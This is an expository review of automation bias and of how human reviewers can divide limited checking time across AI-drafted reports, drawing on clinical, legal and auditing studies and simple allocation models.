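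Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

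Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue images was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments. The rate must have been higher among assessments with wrong advice, because many of the 560 had correct advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

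Studies disagree partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias gave experts tasks that suited them. The studies that found the bias in experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence for it. A professional reviewer with a reason to care about the document may therefore do better than laboratory results suggest, although the trial in Pakistan shows that training does not guarantee this.

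### Revising an AI draft

A draft contains many claims, unlike advice on a diagnosis, which is a single recommendation. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a study at Yale, examined what happened when first-year medical students revised their own notes after seeing an AI's. In May 2025, all 104 students wrote a note on a practice consultation, and 47 of them then received an AI scribe's note on the same consultation and submitted a second version. Older students scored both versions without knowing which was which.

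Nine of the ten parts of the note showed no clear change. The exception was the "chief complaint", which states why the patient came. Its average score fell from 69.1 to 59.6, and the number of students whose entry was unacceptable rose from three to seven. To get full marks, the entry had to include how long the symptoms had lasted, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes included this in that section. Talwalkar and colleagues think the students copied the AI's shorter wording. That is plausible, but with ten comparisons, one result this weak (*P* = .05) could easily be due to chance.

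Of the 12 students with the lowest first scores, 9 improved, while 8 of the top 12 got worse. This may have nothing to do with the AI, because very low and very high scores tend to move towards the average on a second attempt anyway.

With medical scribes, the AI usually writes first and the clinician corrects the draft. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, studied this kind of work with nine ophthalmologists answering 144 questions about cataract surgery. The ophthalmologists wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts of others by hand, and told the AI how to change the rest. The drafts were mostly accurate, but the study found automation bias when errors did occur. Giving the AI instructions took less effort than editing by hand, but it introduced errors. A reviewer who has the AI revise a report should therefore read the new version, including the parts they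 didn't ask it to change.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) suggests that clinicians notice many bad drafts of messages to patients. An AI checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 that they did not. A few kinds of error were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care. These errors would be worrying because they involve missing text, but the difference was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts.

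In a larger trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic, but it can't show whether the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

### Fixed reading lists

All of these experiments used marks, advice or drafts made for the particular case. In much targeted review, an organisation instead tells its reviewers to concentrate on transitions, summaries and exceptions in every report, without any software having examined the text. None of the experiments tested an instruction like that.

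A fixed list of places to check, such as the summary, may mislead reviewers less than software that marks individual claims. When software marks 12 of 200 claims, a reviewer can reasonably suppose that it examined the other 188 and found no errors. A reviewer using a fixed list has no reason to suppose this, because the list is written without examining the report. If automation bias depends on believing that something has already checked the text, a fixed list should cause less of it.

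If reviewers miss errors outside the marked passages because of how they divide their attention, a list of places to check could do as much harm as marks. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of the label. Reviewers may therefore defer to an experienced colleague's list much as they would to a program's, though the study tested advice on individual cases rather than lists.

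An organisation could test whether a list of marked passages draws reviewers' attention away from the rest of a document. It would plant errors inside and outside those passages, give the list to only half of its reviewers, and give everyone the same amount of time to read the whole document. The list would be having this effect if the reviewers who had it found fewer of the errors outside the marked passages than the reviewers who didn't.

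### Remedies

Having people make their own judgement before they see the machine's can reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit code for security flaws, cites research in which this order made people less likely to over-rely on AI. The Yale students worked this way, and Talwalkar and colleagues suggest it may explain why the students' notes changed so little, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's note first. The pathology experts also judged first and still gave up some correct answers, so the method doesn't eliminate the bias.

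The order in which people form their own opinion and see the AI's may matter less than it seems. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors received the AI's opinion as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources. This result concerns overall performance, so one arrangement could still be safer when the AI is wrong.

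Reviewers can form their own judgment first without writing the whole report themselves. They could read a section with the marks hidden, note any doubts, and then turn the marks on. This adds little time because the second pass covers only the marked claims.

Another remedy is to warn people about the particular case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each case. The ratings came from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

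This trial is the best evidence here that a warning can help professionals resist wrong advice. It also supports marking, since a traffic light is a mark. But the trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the general warning, and its main result doesn't show what happened when a light was wrongly green, which would be the dangerous case for a reviewer. The experience with mammograms suggests that the benefit would shrink, and could reverse, if the ratings were poor.

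Explanations seem less promising. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when they make the answer easier to check than to work out alone. A link to the exact sentence in a source should therefore be more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph justifying the AI's claim.

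Making corrections easier may help too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A review form that requires a written reason for every correction, but only a click for approval, could therefore lead reviewers to leave more errors uncorrected.

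Software can also be designed to provide help only when the reviewer requests it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes a mammography system from Radboud University Nijmegen that helps radiologists interpret areas they already find suspicious, instead of directing their initial search. The equivalent for a document would be a checker that assesses a claim only when the reviewer selects it. It would not draw attention away from the other claims, but it would not help the reviewer find errors they never suspect.

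Reviewers may take more care if they know that someone will notice what they miss. Axios, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, mentions a March 2026 paper which found that service workers failed to check AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. An organisation could pay attention by planting a few known errors in unmarked text. This would also measure how often reviewers catch errors there, provided that someone keeps a list and removes every planted error before the document goes out. Planted errors can't show how many real ones remain, so a second person would also have to check a random sample of the unmarked claims after the reviewer has finished. Comparing results from before and after either check is introduced would give some indication of whether reviewers who know about it read the unmarked text more carefully.

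## How to divide a reviewer's attention

A reviewer with a fixed amount of time can compare plans by estimating how many errors each would catch. For each group of passages, the estimate multiplies the number of errors by the share of claims checked and the detection rate. Adding up the groups gives

expected errors caught = Σ *E<sub>g</sub>* × *s<sub>g</sub>* × *d<sub>g</sub>*,

where *E<sub>g</sub>* is the number of errors in group *g*, *s<sub>g</sub>* the share of its claims that the reviewer checks, and *d<sub>g</sub>* the detection rate there. If errors in some groups do more harm than in others, the reviewer multiplies each group's term by the average harm of an error in it. The sum is then the harm prevented.

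### Three ways to spend three hours

In the 200-claim report, the 40 claims in the chosen passages include 4 errors and the other 160 include 4 more. Suppose the reviewer has three hours. They could make 60 careful checks of three minutes each and catch 90% of the errors they cover, or read the whole report at 54 seconds per claim and catch 50%. Both rates are assumptions. The first is slightly above the 85% for monitors checking consent forms, and the second is close to the 48% for developers reviewing code.

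| Plan | Errors caught if the chosen passages hold half the errors | If they hold only a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 careful checks at random | 8 × 30% × 90% = 2.2 | 2.2 |
| All 40 chosen claims and a random 20 of the others | 3.6 + 0.45 = 4.1 | 1.44 + 0.72 = 2.2 |
| Quick reading of everything | 8 × 50% = 4.0 | 4.0 |

If the reviewer chooses well what to check, the mixed plan catches almost twice as many errors as random checks, but only about as many as a quick reading. If the choice is no better than chance, the number of errors the mixed plan catches falls by almost half, while the number a quick reading catches stays the same.

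The break-even point depends on the enrichment *e* of the chosen passages. They hold 1.6*e* errors, and the mixed plan catches 90% of those. It also checks an eighth of the other claims, so it catches 0.9 + 1.26*e* errors in total. That beats random checks whenever enrichment is above 1, but beats the quick reading only above about 2.5. The second threshold changes with the quick reader's detection rate:

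| Detection rate of the quick reading | Enrichment at which the mixed plan does as well | Share of errors the chosen passages must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 24% |
| 40% | 1.8 | 37% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 49% |
| 60% | 3.1 | 62% |

Few of the measurements so far reach the threshold enrichment of 2.5. The last fifth of a long summary had an enrichment of at most about 1.3. The best ratio in the TEMPER study of trial sites corresponds to about 1.6, and at that level the mixed plan would catch 2.9 errors. Only the decision steps in research logs were well above the threshold, at about 5, and a reader of the finished report can't see those steps.

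These totals leave out correct claims that a reviewer changes to wrong ones. In an example from *Who Should Verify?* by Bui and Mai (2026), two AI models each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. They then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were right. One corrected 98 errors but spoiled 122 correct answers, while the other corrected 93 and spoiled 66. If the reviewer of the 200-claim report spoiled 1% of the correct claims they looked at, the quick reading would add 1.9 errors and the mixed plan 0.6. The net gain would then be 2.1 for the quick reading and 3.5 for the mixed plan.

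The plans also leave different error rates in the unchecked text. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives this rate as the overall error rate times the share of errors outside the checked claims, divided by the share of claims left unchecked. In the mixed plan, 44% of the errors and 70% of the claims are unchecked on average, so the rate is 4% × 0.44 / 0.70, or 2.5%. After 60 random checks, the rate would still be 4%.

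### When a single check is worth its cost

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who can ignore a scientific paper, trust it, or verify it. The same reasoning applies to a single claim. Let ρ be the probability that the claim is right, *V* the value of using a right claim, *D* the damage from using a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a check. The three choices have these payoffs:

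- ignoring the claim: 0
- trusting it: ρ*V* − (1 − ρ)*D*
- verifying it, and using it only if it is right: ρ*V* − *c*

Verifying a claim is better than ignoring it if ρ is above *c*/*V*, and better than trusting it if ρ is below 1 − *c*/*D*. Verifying is therefore the best choice only for claims of intermediate reliability, since very doubtful ones are better ignored and very reliable ones can be trusted unchecked. As *c* rises, the two cutoffs move closer together. They meet when *c* reaches *VD*/(*V* + *D*), and above that value verifying is never the best choice.

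Suppose a right claim saves the reader 20 minutes, a wrong one takes 60 minutes to fix, and a check takes 3. Checking is then worthwhile for claims that are between 15% and 95% likely to be right. The reviewer should therefore check the claims in the chosen passages, which are right 90% of the time, and trust the others, which are right 97.5% of the time. But if one of the others is a load limit, and an error in it would take 600 minutes to fix, the upper cutoff for that claim rises to 99.5%, so the reviewer should check it too.

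Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a fraction *d* of them, checking a claim is better than trusting it when (1 − ρ) × *d* × *D* is greater than *c*, where ρ is the probability that the claim is correct, *D* is the time saved by catching an error, and *c* is the time the check takes. For the chosen passages, a 3-minute check saves an average of 10% × 90% × 60 = 5.4 minutes.

In Kuhle's model, a reader deciding whether to check a paper also weighs what else they could be checking. As writing takes less effort, more papers compete for the same attention, and readers give up more to verify each one. As that effort approaches zero, readers verify almost nothing and judge papers by their authors' reputations. This is a theoretical result, but a reviewer with a growing pile of AI reports faces a similar pressure. The model includes only the value of what a check reveals about one item. A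 random check also provides evidence about unchecked claims, so it can be worthwhile even if it fails Kuhle's test.

Ranking claims by harm as well as risk of error may not change much in practice. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) ranks AI outputs by their risk of error, whether a reviewer could act on the error, its impact and the resources needed for review. With a 20% review budget, this ranking performed almost the same as ranking by risk alone on the paper's measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can act on.

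### How long to spend on each claim

The three plans give every claim they cover the same amount of time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses search theory, which Koopman developed for the US Navy, to work out how long a check should last. Suppose a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, and the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long they have already looked. The chance of finding the error within *t* minutes is then 1 − e<sup>−*t*/κ</sup>. The best plan is to check only the claims that are likely enough to contain an error, and to spend enough time on each that every checked claim has the same chance of a remaining error.

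The detection rates in the three plans fit this curve. If the detection rate is 90% at three minutes per claim, then κ is 1.3 minutes and the rate at 54 seconds is 50%. For the 200-claim report, the best division of three hours is 2 minutes 21 seconds for each claim in the chosen passages and 32 seconds for each of the others. The detection rates would be 83% and 34%, and every claim would have about a 1.7% chance of containing an undiscovered error.

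A reviewer who divided their time this way would catch 4.7 errors, more than under any of the three plans. If the chosen passages held only a fifth of the errors, the reviewer would still catch 3.5, compared with 2.2 under the mixed plan. Reading everything with uneven care is a good way to use a guess about where errors are, because the reviewer misses far fewer errors if the guess is wrong.

The times shouldn't be taken literally. In 32 seconds a reviewer can notice a contradiction or an implausible number, but often can't open a source. If most errors can be found only by checking the sources, the short checks will catch far fewer than 34% of them. Lijo also found that the formula for checking time fails with other detection curves.

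The same model gives an error rate below which checking a draft takes more time than it saves. That rate is about 0.85% of drafts in Lijo's example, where a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find an error and 10 to fix it, and an error that gets through leads to 600 minutes of lost time. By the same calculation that gives the upper limits for clean samples, an organisation would need 352 clean audits in a row to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was that low.

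### Experiments on targeted checking

Bui and Mai tested how much targeting saves when an auditor must choose between review procedures, such as keeping a model's original answers or using an AI reviewer's corrected ones. The auditor pays for each verified answer. In the targeted audit, the auditor buys the answers expected to help most in identifying the best procedure, and stops when the remaining answers cannot change the result by more than one percentage point.

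| Order in which the auditor buys answers | Verified answers needed, 700 multiple-choice questions | Verified answers needed, 256 numerical reports |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 599.0 | 247.7 |
| At random, starting where the procedures disagree | 250.2 | 159.2 |
| Best simple order, chosen in advance | 239.2 | 159.2 |
| Entropy-based rule | 250.6 | 154.3 |
| Targeted audit | 222.7 | 157.3 |

The targeted audit needed 6.9% fewer verified answers than the best simple order on the multiple-choice questions and 1.2% fewer on the numerical reports. On the numerical reports, a rule based on entropy (uncertainty about which procedure was best) did better still. The big reduction came from starting with the items on which the procedures disagreed, which anyone can identify without a sophisticated method. However, the auditor only had to choose a procedure, not find every error.

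Bui and Mai's third test shows why that difference matters. A local AI model had written 48 reports on the accuracy of electricity forecasts in Singapore. One procedure kept the figure quoted in each report, and the other copied the latest result from the model's calculations. The two figures differed in only five reports, and both were wrong in all five, so checking those five was enough to prove that the procedures were equally accurate. But when Bui and Mai recomputed all 48 figures, they found that the procedures had produced the same wrong figure in another 35 reports. A reviewer who checked only the disagreements would have missed 35 of the 40 wrong reports.

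Lijo tested how an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, decides how much to check. The reviewer received one-page briefs, each with nine financial figures, and Lijo had introduced an error into at most one figure per brief. It could look up one line of the company's accounts at a time, so checking all nine figures took nine lookups. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

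When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it usually checked everything or nothing. At 2%, it made no lookups in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more it did so in all of them. Partial checking still had some value. In a separate test with 25 flawed drafts for each number of lookups, a single lookup caught 32% of the errors, about twice the 15% expected from a random one. Three lookups caught 48%, compared with at most 45% for three random ones. The reviewer seems to have had a good idea of where to look first, but little idea of where to look after that.

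Lijo then told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts had an error, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure. When it had the true rate, no brief kept a wrong figure. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

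The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked at a line that exposed it, so it missed the error only when it didn't look at such a line. The reviewer was a single AI model following costs given in its instructions, and the result may not apply to people. It does suggest that an organisation shouldn't give an AI reviewer an old or optimistic error rate and let it decide how much to check.

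Random checks can correct an overoptimistic belief about quality. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) propose a method for auditing a long stream of AI decisions. An auditor checks every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-checks the others at random. An error in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, because it represents other errors that nobody saw. An error among the low-confidence decisions lowers the threshold slightly. If the organisation allows 10% of errors to go undetected and spot-checks 5% of the decisions above the threshold, an error in a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as an error among the low-confidence decisions.

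Over time, the share of errors that escape settles at the chosen level, even if the confidence scores are poor. But with 5% spot checks, this guarantee has a margin of more than 20 divided by the expected number of errors, so it is useless for one report with 8 errors and becomes informative only after hundreds of errors. It also holds only if auditors recognise every error they check.

### AI systems that propose specific errors

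A quick first pass by software can help a reviewer choose what to check carefully, but screening more items brings diminishing returns. In the theoretical model of *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026), screening four times as many items with the same number of careful checks at most doubles the improvement from screening.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific form of help called OSVerify. An AI model splits a mathematical proof into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors at each level. It has to identify which step is wrong and explain why. A second AI model, or another run of the same one, then judges whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Experts receive only the proofs with no confirmed serious error.

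Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with taking 16 votes on each whole proof. When each method was allowed to reject up to 5% of valid proofs, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer invalid proofs on average. On research-level problems with one model, 42% of invalid proofs reached experts with OSVerify, compared with 64% with voting. In a related test, models judged specific proposed errors much more accurately than whole proofs. The researchers used weak models to imitate problems beyond an AI's ability. They also set the rejection thresholds using the test problems, which probably inflated the results.

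With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after correction. Experts can confirm or reject a precise objection to a proof, and the same format should suit a report. "The source gives this figure for 2023, not 2024" is easier to check than a highlighted sentence. Nobody has shown that OSVerify works as well outside mathematics. Because of automation bias, it is also safer for reviewers to make their own checks before reading a list of objections.

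### A procedure for one report

The following procedure divides about 60 careful checks across a report with 200 claims. Some parts are better supported by evidence than others, and no study seems to have tested the whole procedure on AI-generated text.

1. Use about 25 checks on the claims that could do the most harm, such as doses, deadlines, large sums and recommendations that many people will read. This step follows from the allocation rule and has no direct test. Its advantage is that a reviewer can see what a claim is about before knowing whether it is wrong.

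2. Use about 10 checks to see whether the report keeps the source's most important conditions. Starting from the source helped AI checkers find omissions in medical notes, but the benefit for human reviewers is an inference.

3. Check a random 20 of the remaining claims. The statistics behind this step are well established, and medical laboratories have used random checks to test automatic release. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly advises auditors to choose work by importance and warning signs but keep some audits random, so that they can follow trends.

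4. Keep about 5 checks for tracing errors. If an estimate of market size is wrong, look for forecasts that use it, then go back to where the estimate came from and see what else depends on the same source. Logs of research agents show wrong early commitments spreading to later steps, but this way of using them in a review is untested.

5. If the random sample contains an error, read the whole report, spending more time on passages like the one that failed. Factories have long used this rule when a sample fails, but no one seems to have tested it on reports.

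The reviewer needs time in reserve for the last step. Suppose the 20 random claims come from 160, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the errors they check. The sample will then lead to a full reading 11% of the time if the 160 claims include one error, 38% if they include 4, and 86% if they include 16. If the sample contains several errors, it will often make more sense to send the report back than to correct it line by line.

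Shortening the report may help more than any way of dividing the checks. *More Claims, Less Evidence* recommends either checking more as the number of claims grows or limiting the length of the output. A reviewer who has time for 60 careful checks can cover 30% of a 200-claim report but all of a 60-claim one.

### When a duty rules out sampling

Some professional duties require checking every item. Lawyers must not cite invented cases to a court, so each case cited in a filing needs to be checked, even if a random sample of the citations contained no errors and the tool has been reliable in the past.

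The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI, lets experience with a tool influence how much a lawyer checks. An article in the National Law Review calls this "precisely the wrong guidance", because a lawyer who trusts a familiar tool may file fake citations. It points out that developers keep changing their models and safeguards, so last week's experience may not predict today's reliability. The opinion itself describes these tools as "a rapidly moving target".
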